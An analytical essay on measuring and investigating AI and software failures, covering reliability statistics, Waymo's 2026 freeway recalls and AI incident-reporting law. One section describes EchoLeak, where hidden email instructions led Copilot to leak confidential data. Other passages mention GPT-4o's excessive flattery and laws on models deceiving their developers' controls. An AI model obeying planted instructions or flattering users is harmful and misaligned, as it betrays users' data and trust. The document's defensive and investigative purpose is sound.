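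Failure rates for individual parts also leave out how the parts affect one another. Two Boeing 787 batteries malfunctioned in 2013 within 52,000 flight hours. If the predicted rate of one failure in 10 million flight hours had been right, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. Low battery voltage also shut down the ventilation that should have carried smoke out of the aircraft. The fault that produced the smoke therefore disabled the protection against it, even though the software had met all its requirements.

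Past frequencies may also stop applying when a system changes. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing persuaded itself, and tried to persuade regulators, that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker, the KC-46. The MAX version differed in ways pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. A company makes a similar assumption if it relies on a chatbot's old error rate after moving it from questions about opening hours to questions about medicines.

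### How a fixed flaw produces a rate

Reliability theorists assign probabilities to software failures even though software faults are deterministic. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that a program which fails on one input will fail on it again until somebody removes the fault. But nobody can predict exactly which inputs will arrive next, so the failures occur randomly.

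Their model starts with every situation the program might have to handle, which they call a demand. For a nuclear reactor's shutdown software, a demand would be a whole sequence of temperatures, pressures and flows. Some demands make the program fail, and these form its failure set. Each demand also has a probability of arriving. The chance that the program fails on the next demand is the total probability of the failure set:

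P(failure) = sum of P(x) over every demand x in the failure set.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot always gives a dangerous answer to questions containing any of three misspelt brand names. The misspellings occur in 20, 5 and 1 of every 100,000 questions, so the failure rate is 26 per 100,000. Correcting the first fault would reduce the rate to 6 per 100,000. An engineer who finds the faults knows what to repair and can use the frequency of each misspelling to calculate how much each repair would lower the failure rate.

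In the same model, the failure rate can change even when the software does not. If a hospital started sending its patients to the pharmacy's website, and the share of conversations about drug combinations rose from 2% to 10%, the overall rate would rise from 15 dangerous answers per million conversations to 75. Littlewood and colleagues therefore treat reliability as a property of a program in a particular environment. They know of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another.

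Part of the dispute is about the word "random". In *From Our Readers*, a letter defending probabilistic risk assessment, Vesely, Fragola and Stamatelatos (2002) explain that engineers use it to mean that a probability distribution can describe when failures happen, not that failures have no cause. Many chatbots are also random in the everyday sense, because the software selects words partly by chance. The same question may therefore get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next.

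### What each side concedes

Critical equipment in civil aircraft is required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. The reliability theorists Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that nobody could demonstrate this level of safety for complex software before it entered service, whether by testing, by modelling its structure or by pointing to good engineering practice.

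Littlewood and Strigini (2011) repeated the conclusion almost twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They acknowledge that cheaper computers now allow far more simulated testing, but a tester must then ask whether the simulation is realistic and whether it recognises every failure. They also report that some experts they respect reject probabilities for design faults because they think such numbers tempt people to delude themselves. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who recommend better engineering practices still have to show that those practices make accidents less frequent. They also see a benefit in calculations that may reveal that nobody has good grounds for confidence.

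Vesely and colleagues concede that most risk assessments model only whether equipment runs, so an air conditioner that runs but fails to cool a control room would not count as a failure. Most assessments also include the effects of management only indirectly, through the plant's failure data. They consider a single figure inadequate without a range, which they say often spans a factor of ten or more. They see these as faults in how people apply the method, and think the ranking of risks is usually more reliable than the total.

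Leveson disputes only whether the calculation for the two valves is complete. According to the MIT slides, the traditional techniques work well on the problems they were designed for, such as failures of well-understood mechanical parts.

The positions differ less than they appear to if the analyst separates the probability that a flaw exists from the probability that an existing flaw leads to a failure. Suppose each relief valve sticks once in 1,000 uses, independently of the other. With correct wiring, both stick once in a million uses. With the wiring error, the operator never opens the second valve, so the pressure stays too high once in 1,000 uses. An analyst who sees a 10% chance of such an error should put the overall risk at about 1 in 10,000 (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.000001). Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible wiring error.

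The 10% is a judgement that cannot be calculated from the valves' failure records. Leveson could fairly reply that an engineer with a circuit diagram would soon replace it with a yes or a no, and that is better whenever someone can inspect the design. A learned model has no written rules to inspect, so the analyst has to include the remaining uncertainty.

### When safeguards miss the same cases

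A second safeguard prevents fewer severe failures when both safeguards can fail for the same reason. Suppose two automatic checks examine every answer a chatbot gives, and each misses 1 dangerous answer in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both checks miss 1 dangerous answer in a million. But if a tenth of each check's misses have a cause that affects both, these shared misses alone amount to 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. The remaining misses coincide less than once in a million, so they add little to that rate.

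| Misses by each check | Share of misses with a common cause | Dangerous answers that pass both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |

Reducing the shared causes from 10% to 1% would help the company about as much as making each check ten times better. A third check with the same weakness would add almost nothing.

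Engineers call this common-cause failure and call the 10% a beta factor. According to Vesely and colleagues, the US nuclear regulator estimates beta factors from records of equipment that failed together. Developers of AI safeguards would need similar records to justify their own beta factors.

Leveson's most serious example is the chemical plant at Bhopal in India, where a release of toxic gas killed thousands of people in 1984. The vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts, refrigeration unit and several monitoring instruments were all out of operation at once. Leveson attributes this to engineering and management decisions that affected all of them. Multiplying their separate failure probabilities would instead make it look like an extraordinary coincidence.

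Checks can also fail together without a shared mistake. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs, like the pharmacy's unusually worded questions, are harder than others. Suppose 1% of dangerous answers are hard to recognise, and each check misses a tenth of those and none of the rest. Each check then misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous answers overall. Multiplying those rates predicts that both will miss 1 in 1,000,000, but they both miss 1 in 10,000, even if their errors on any particular answer are independent. In experiments with separately written versions of the same program, using several versions improved reliability much less than independence would predict. The same answers may well be hard for two language models with similar training data, so a developer should measure how often both miss a case instead of multiplying their error rates.

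### Many deployments of one model

A similar problem arises when many organisations use one model. Suppose 1,000 clinics use software to pick out urgent messages from patients, and each clinic's software has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of developing a fault that stops it recognising them. If every clinic has different software and the faults are independent, an average of one clinic's software fails each year. If they all use a single model and the fault affects every clinic at once, there are no failures in most years, but about once in 1,000 years the software fails at all 1,000 clinics.

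Although the average rate is the same, the chance of ten years without any failure is about 1 in 22,000 with separate software and 99% with the shared model. An analyst might count 10,000 clinic-years without a failure as strong evidence of safety, when the clinics sharing the model had provided only ten independent trials.

Most flaws lie between these extremes, because clinics share the software but receive different messages. A flaw that only an unusual message can trigger will probably appear at one clinic first. Sharing a model then helps, because the supplier can learn from that clinic and repair the software everywhere. The danger is greatest when an update or an outside event affects all the clinics at once.

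NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of a flaw in how its software handled freeway construction zones. It lists 3,871 affected vehicles and puts the share with the defect at 100%. Thirteen cars drove into such zones in the spring of 2026: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. An analyst who treated these as 13 independent events would greatly overstate the evidence, since they happened on only three days. But Waymo could also update every affected car in two weeks, whereas no one could retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly.

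Other flaws could affect as many cars. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. A storm could expose many of them to that flaw within an hour.

### The rule of three

If a system has never failed severely, an analyst can still calculate how high its failure rate might be. Let p be the chance of a failure in one trial. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of the 95% range is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

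(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. By this rule, 1,000 of the pharmacy chain's precursors without a loss would be only just compatible with a 3 in 1,000 chance that a precursor leads to a loss, though the true chance could also be zero.

For the clinics, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 per year if their faults are independent. If the shared model always fails everywhere at once, there were only ten trials, and the limit is about 26% by the exact formula, which gives a slightly lower figure than 3 / n when there are so few trials. The rule also holds only if the trials resemble future use and someone would have noticed a failure.

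Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who has no earlier opinion about a program and watches it run for a certain time without a failure. They conclude that the observer should give it only an even chance of running for the same time again without a failure. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

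A developer's track record gives only limited assurance about its next program. If a company's method has produced a sufficiently reliable program n times out of n, the same reasoning gives a chance of (n + 1) / (n + 2) that it will do so again. After eight successes, this leaves a one-in-ten chance that the ninth program is not reliable enough.

Testing and repair also bring diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures was about 3.7 times as long by the 130th failure as it had been at the 40th, but total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. A tester with one computer would never see such a fault, but a fleet of 4,000 cars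 running day and night would accumulate 5,000 years of operation in 15 months.

### Fatal crashes and the miles needed

The best-known use of this calculation for driverless cars is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving at 25 mph around the clock would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths at the human rate.

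Waymo has now reached the smaller figure. Its cars drove 50 million of their 271.3 million driverless miles in the three months to June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. At that pace, they would have passed 275 million miles in early July.

But those miles include at least one death. *Data*, an Arizona news report based on federal crash records, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and died after another car hit him and drove away. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to meet RAND's standard, and any further deaths would raise that figure. The software may have had little to do with this death, but an analyst should not simply leave it out, because the death rate for human drivers also includes deaths that the driver being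 counted did not cause.

At the national rate for human drivers, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles. A driver with that same rate could easily have zero, one or two by chance. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, which make up little of Waymo's driving. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. Those figures imply about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. If the benchmark had no error, the exact 95% interval for three crashes would put the reduction between 85% and 99%. If people die in much the same kinds of crash that seriously injure them, Waymo's death rate is probably low as well. That assumption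 is reasonable for collisions on city streets but weaker for hazards the cars have rarely met, such as road workers in a closed freeway lane.

There is much less evidence about other fleets. An analysis for the California State Assembly reported about 4.2 million miles of driverless testing in the state in the year to November 2025. Even if no one died in that testing, the true rate could be as high as 72 deaths per 100 million miles, about 66 times the human rate.

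Waymo would need more than 40 years at its present pace to reach 8.8 billion miles, and by then it would have replaced its software many times. A larger fleet would get there sooner but have more crashes. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per mile was falling. If the fleet drove ten times as many miles each year, even a rate of three serious crashes per 271 million miles would produce about 22 a year.

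### Whether minor incidents predict severe ones

When disasters are too rare to count, an analyst might infer their risk from the number of small failures. In 1931, Heinrich, who devised the domino model, estimated from insurance and company records that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. People usually draw these numbers as a triangle, and many safety managers concluded that reducing the events at the bottom would also reduce the deaths at the top.

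In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) found from the records of more than 25,000 American mining establishments that less severe injuries helped to predict later deaths. A mine with poor supervision or worn equipment probably has more accidents of every kind.

Other studies found that fewer recorded incidents did not mean fewer deaths. In Finnish construction, Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that deaths were more frequent when recorded accidents were fewer. Barnett and Wang (2000) found that major American airlines with more non-fatal incidents had no higher risk of passenger deaths, and tended to have a lower one. Reporting may explain part of this, since a careful organisation may record more of its small failures. If so, a company that rewards managers for low incident counts may lose warnings of severe failures.

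Bellamy (2015) found that the ratio of minor to fatal injuries in Dutch workplace accidents also varied by hazard. Preventing cut fingers, for example, does little to protect people who work on roofs. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, describes workplace safety and the safety of engineered systems as almost totally different fields. A ratio from factory injuries is therefore a poor guide to software failures.

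Waymo's figures suggest that the ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes among human drivers doesn't carry over to driverless cars. The human benchmark has about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes. At that rate, Waymo's 182 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were about three. If the human ratio applied, a count this low would occur less than 1% of the time. Using the triangle to estimate serious crashes would therefore have made the cars look more dangerous than they were. It would make a system look safer than it is if the system's minor failures are rare but its major ones are catastrophic.

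The studies are easier to reconcile if small events are useful evidence about a particular disaster only when they are part of a sequence of events that can lead to it. For example, a car entering a closed lane is a precursor to a collision with a road worker, but a scraped bumper in a car park need not be.

### Waymo's freeway ban in November 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A year later, California banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways, although their injury rate was still far below human drivers'. The recall report, Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) and Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese account of Waymo's later filings, describe these events.

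| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software |
| 29 July | Waymo begins to reopen freeway rides to the public, starting in Phoenix |
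| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars enter closed freeway lanes, and Waymo sets new limits |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter a closed construction area |
| 11 November | California bans driverless Waymo cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles |

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The DMV also pointed to a car that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic. Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had involved no collisions or injuries, but it also suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets.

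One of the November recalls concerned the closed lanes. Waymo was still working on a permanent repair when it filed that recall, and TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* describes the interim remedy as keeping the cars off freeways. The other concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. In May, a car stopped correctly at an officer's signal, but after crossing traffic hid the officer from view, it drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo found that the software did not reliably retain the signal once the person who gave it was out of view. The company finished updating the cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

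### What each method could have shown beforehand

No one could have learned about the problem with closed lanes from Waymo's injury rate, because the comparison with human drivers counts only crashes and, as Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out, leaves out freeways. According to *Data*, the federal crash records contained no Phoenix crash connected with freeway construction, although six cars had driven into construction zones there. The federal order does not require companies to report near misses, so these six incidents were missing from the files that most outside analysts use.

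Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a related criticism of such totals when he told reporters that safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026). The low rate is still good evidence about city streets, but it would be a mistake to extend it to freeways, where the cars meet different hazards at higher speeds.

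An incident database contained a warning almost five months before the ban. OECD's *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026) recorded the first construction-zone recall on 18 June. It showed that the hazard had occurred in two states, but one entry for a recall could not show how often the cars entered closed lanes or whether the repair had worked.

A count of the entries themselves would have been more useful, especially with a measure of exposure. Waymo reported 13 entries in April and May and 11 between 1 October and 9 November. Without the number of freeway miles or closures in each period, outsiders cannot tell whether the June update reduced the rate. Waymo had also enlarged its Californian service area in August (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*). That month the California Public Utilities Commission,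 the state's other regulator of driverless taxis, approved an updated passenger safety plan for a wider area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

A hazard analysis could have identified the problem before the first passenger rode on a freeway. An engineer using STPA would ask when an ordinary command to change lanes becomes unsafe, and one obvious answer is when the lane is closed and has workers in it. Waymo also had an early example in April 2024, when one of its cars in San Francisco pulled into an area blocked by cones beside a freeway ramp and other vehicles followed. Six Waymo cars got stuck, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). At the time, Waymo used the Bay Area's freeways only with a human driver, so the car could not leave by the freeway.

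It is harder to say whether the engineer would have found this flaw. Waymo attributed the spring entries to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second case is the kind of conflict between safeguards that STPA's list can reveal, but it is easier to see in hindsight.

By June, Waymo had also investigated the causes. It had changed how the software recognised construction zones and weighed them against other hazards, made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, and given its remote staff more ways to help. But eleven more cars entered closed lanes in the autumn. Waymo may have missed some causes, or its repairs may have only partly fixed the ones it found. It could learn this only by counting later entries. Waymo may have had a similar problem with school buses. Federal investigators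 are examining whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said the repair was in place.

The DMV acted before anyone was injured, and the statistics support that decision better than Waymo's reply suggests. Eleven entries without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to 24% per entry, even if all eleven were independent. Three of them happened on the same day, which makes the record even weaker evidence of safety.

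Waymo could also use the rule of three to test its next repair. Suppose the old software entered one in every 500 closed lanes it encountered. If the new software passed 1,500 closures without entering any, Waymo could be 95% confident that the new rate was lower than the old one. The closures would have to vary in layout, lighting and traffic as much as those the cars will meet later, and ten cars passing the same cones on one night should not count as ten closures.

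## What incident reports must contain for either analysis

An analyst calculating a rate needs figures for all use of a system, while an investigator needs a detailed record of one failure and the decisions behind it. The pharmacy in the invented example had both, but outsiders had neither the number of closed lanes that Waymo's cars had passed nor the engineering records that might explain why the June repair fell short.

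| Method | What it needs | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Control-structure analysis | Who could have prevented the failure | The supplier, the chain's managers and its pharmacists |
| | What each of them knew | The supplier had tested the update on general questions only |
| | What feedback they had | Two complaints had gone to the marketing department |
| | The organisational decisions behind this | Managers had cut the daily reading to save money |
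| Rate | A definition fixed before anyone counts | A conversation in which the chatbot gives dangerous advice about combining drugs |
| | A rule for counting repeats | One incident per conversation |
| | Exposure | 8,000 conversations about drug combinations |

Both methods also need the exact software version. An investigator uses it to find the change that introduced a fault, and an analyst uses it to compare failures before and after that change.

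Incident reports alone cannot supply the exposure, because a company without incidents files no reports. Suppose one company's chatbot gives 10 dangerous answers in 1 million conversations and another's gives none in 5 million. If companies state their usage only when they report an incident, an analyst will calculate an industry rate of 10 per million, when the true rate is 10 in 6 million, or about 1.7 per million. A regulator that wants rates therefore has to collect usage figures regularly from every company.

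Cybersecurity partly solves the problem of repeats through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each known software flaw one identifier. Paeth and colleagues explain that this lets everyone refer to the flaw consistently. If AI incident reports included an identifier for the flaw and a separate count of events, the pharmacy could report one defective release and four dangerous answers, and analysts could count either flaws or events.

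### What a news-based record leaves out

Incident 106 in the AI Incident Database concerns Luda, a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The database's technical classification lists the cause as "distributional bias", which means roughly that the model learned from data that misrepresented the world. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* uses this entry to show how little such a label explains. With more information, an investigator might learn, for example, whether the developer's instructions to the people who rated the model's answers had led to biased feedback. The label also doesn't show who approved the chatbot for release, what tests they had seen, or whether users had already complained.

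The entry is also of little use for calculating a rate. An analyst would need to know how many conversations the chatbot held and how many of them contained such remarks, but the database has one record for the whole incident. The news articles attached to a record may add details, but journalists seldom see a company's logs or the minutes of its meetings.

### Records for incidents involving AI agents

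*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, sorts possible causes of incidents involving AI agents into three categories and matches the causes to the records an investigator would need.

| Category | Possible causes | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the "scaffolding", which is the code that connects a model to its tools | System documentation, logs of changes to the model, logs from the scaffolding |
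| Contextual factors | An unclear task, a faulty tool or one with too many permissions, false or malicious information | The user's request, the web pages or emails the agent received, the tools' versions, permissions and error messages |
| Cognitive errors | A failure to detect relevant information, interpret it, choose a suitable action or carry it out | The model's reasoning trace (the text it produces while working through a problem), its answers and its actions |

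Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean a visible flaw in what an agent does, without assuming that agents think as people do. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add card payments to a website. The agent might miss payment code that already exists (an error of observation), treat a monthly subscription as a single charge (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision), or leave out the handling of declined cards (action).

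Several categories can apply to the same incident. Cognitive errors come last in the causal chain because system and contextual factors produce them. An investigator who stopped at the agent's error would repeat the mistake of blaming only the operator for the Tempe crash.

### EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to its users' email. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot processed the email, the instructions could make its language model reveal confidential information, even if the employee did nothing. Security researchers found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it.

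The public accounts describe what happened but leave open why the model complied. An investigator would have at least four possible causes to test.

| Possible cause | Category | Record that would test it | Repair if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters missed the hidden instructions or the outgoing data | System | What entered and left each filter | Better filters |
| Copilot could read email from strangers alongside confidential data | Contextual | The list of tools and permissions | Narrower access |
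| The model treated the attacker's text as a request from the user | Cognitive (understanding) | The complete input and the reasoning trace | Clearer marking of where each text came from |
| The model distinguished the two and complied anyway | Cognitive (decision) | The reasoning trace | Training to refuse such instructions |

The last two would look identical to anyone who saw only the email and the leaked data. A reasoning trace could help separate them, but a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

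Investigators can get stronger evidence by replaying the incident and changing one thing at a time, which requires the same model version, settings and scaffolding. Suppose the model leaks data in 400 of 1,000 replays of an attacker's email with the old filter and in none of 1,000 with a new one. By the rule of three, the leak rate for that email with the new filter is probably below 0.3%. A detailed record of one failure can therefore yield a rate, but only for one kind of attack. The rate of leaks in actual use would also depend on how many such emails attackers send and how they vary them.

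The framework covers design choices but has no category for the managers who approved them, so an investigator using CAST would still have to ask who decided to let Copilot read email from strangers and what warnings the decision-makers had received. Sidhu and colleagues list records that would help, including approval and escalation procedures, documented safeguards, and a register of the assumptions behind risk assessments.

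In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and the model became excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but might have caused the problem in combination. A change log would list those changes, but to find out why nobody caught their combined effect, an investigator would also need to know who was responsible for testing them together and what results that person saw.

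### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition remains in the current text, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Near misses do not count, so a company would not have to report a flaw like EchoLeak if researchers found it before anyone was harmed.

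Article 73 of the Act gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report after they learn of a serious incident, 10 days if someone died, and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI*, a guide to the rules in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna, explains that providers must report as soon as they establish a causal link between their system and the incident, or find one reasonably likely. A provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

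This trigger creates a problem for both methods because the provider has to form a view about the cause before the authority hears of the incident. The number of reports therefore depends partly on how readily companies accept that their system was involved, and investigators may never receive the cases whose cause was hardest to see. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that companies have criticised several terms in the definition as vague, and two companies may well read them differently.

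According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's form for these reports initially requires a provider to state only what went wrong and the likely cause. The provider can leave the definitive cause for the final report. The form also has fields for the start and end of an incident but does not define them. The end could be the day the provider repaired the system or the day the harm stopped, so durations are hard to compare.

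The EU's code of practice is meant to help developers of the most capable general-purpose models fulfil a separate reporting duty. The code's third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, committed signatories to report the chain of events as far as they could reconstruct it, and to provide a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them. The Commission had not explained how to conduct such an analysis or what evidence to use.

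California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. Developers must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must explain why the event qualifies and describe it briefly, but need not include a root-cause analysis.

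New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which would have left investigators with almost no incidents to study.

The OECD has published 29 criteria that governments and organisations can use to design their own forms. Its questions about causes are more detailed than the Commission's. A reporter can state whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, choose categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, and describe failures in the data, model or system. These categories make reports easier to sort, but a reporter can easily end the explanation too early, at a label such as "human error".

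| Rules | Do near misses count? | Must reporters give causes? | Must they give the number of uses? | Can outsiders see the reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | No | Likely cause first, definitive cause later | No | No general right |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | No | Root-cause analysis under the code's third draft | No | No general right |
| California, SB 53 | Only certain cases of deception | Brief description of the event | No | No duty to publish |
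| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | No | No duty to publish |
| OECD criteria | Not as incidents | Yes, in detail | No | Depends on who adopts them |

Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission's and OECD's forms cover dates, systems, causes and effects. An analyst could use these to count incidents by type but would have to find exposure data elsewhere. Mengesha and colleagues add that reports under the AI Act go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. Outsiders can learn more from the American crash-reporting order, which at least lets them look up individual crashes.

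### Which rules apply in December 2026

Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires providers to report incidents involving high-risk systems, formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the main rules for these systems, including those provisions but not Article 73. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system and so nothing to report.

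Companies also lack final guidance from the European Commission, which published draft guidance and a form in September 2025 but had not issued the final version by July 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Even after December 2027, the reports will not cover every high-risk system. The amended Act generally exempts systems that were already on the market unless their design changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. As companies replace older systems, the reporting duty will cover more of the systems in use. The number of reports could rise every year even if the systems failed no more often.

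The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 under Article 113 of the Act, and the law firm Reed Smith notes that formal enforcement began a year later. California's law is also in force, and New York's will apply from 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026, and the OECD's criteria are voluntary.

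The Digital Omnibus also gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI. The Office is responsible for most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can inspect premises, examine records, question staff and order a company to preserve data. An investigator using CAST would want these powers, since they cannot learn from a log why a manager approved a release. But the Office has these powers to enforce the law and can impose fines, so staff may be less open with its officials than with an investigator who could not punish their employer. The Office must publish its decisions on violations and binding commitments, but it need not publish the incident reports.

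### The case for wide reporting

Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, however minor, partly because a harm that looks trivial in each case can be serious in total. A credit model that wrongly costs each applicant a few euros would never cause a "serious" incident for any one of them, but it could cost people across a region millions.

Some harms also arise from interactions between systems that each work as intended. In Germany, fuel retailers' pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose, although nobody had coordinated them. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) uses this example to criticise the Commission's draft guidance, which assumes that one system causes an incident in a single event. Leveson makes the same objection to testing parts separately. If each retailer had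 to report only its own system's malfunctions, the price rise would go unreported.

Legal definitions can also miss events that regulators would want to know about. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required companies to report an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, but may not cover future incidents.

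Wide reporting also reveals changes sooner. Suppose a system usually has 100 near misses and two injuries a year, and a faulty update doubles both. Four injuries would be weak evidence of a change, because a system that averages two a year will have four or more about 14% of the time by chance. A system that averages 100 near misses a year would almost never have 200 by chance. The comparison works only if staff report near misses as consistently as before and the near misses follow the same causal path as the injuries.

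### The case for narrow reporting

The main objection is the amount of work. At the pharmacy's rate of 15 dangerous answers per million conversations, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce 1,500 reports a day. If an official spent half an hour on each, reading the reports for this one product would take about 94 full-time staff. The company would first have to find the dangerous answers and write the reports. For the same reason, NHTSA refused to require near-miss reports.

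Companies could automate only some of this. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. More sensitive monitors would find more incidents but also raise more false alarms for staff to check.

Deciding whether to report a minor event takes more judgement than deciding whether to report a death, and a careful company may report more minor events than a careless one. Narrow reporting rules produce fewer reports, but companies are more likely to apply them in the same way, and officials have time to investigate each report.

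A regulator could require a full causal account of severe incidents, and of near misses that only luck kept from becoming severe, but only a monthly total for the rest, along with the number of times the system was used. Investigators could examine a random sample of the minor cases. Sampling one in 500 of the chatbot's dangerous answers would give them three a day, and the causes they found would be representative of all the dangerous answers the company had detected, because the sample was random.

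### Privacy, secrecy and the life of a log

Causal analysis requires far more private information than calculating a rate does. The pharmacy could publish the figures "6" and "8,000" without identifying anyone, but its investigator had to read a conversation in which a customer described her medicines. If the pharmacy had removed the word "warfarin" to protect her, the record would not have shown that the answer was dangerous. Replacing names with codes offers limited protection because attackers can sometimes identify people from the remaining details.

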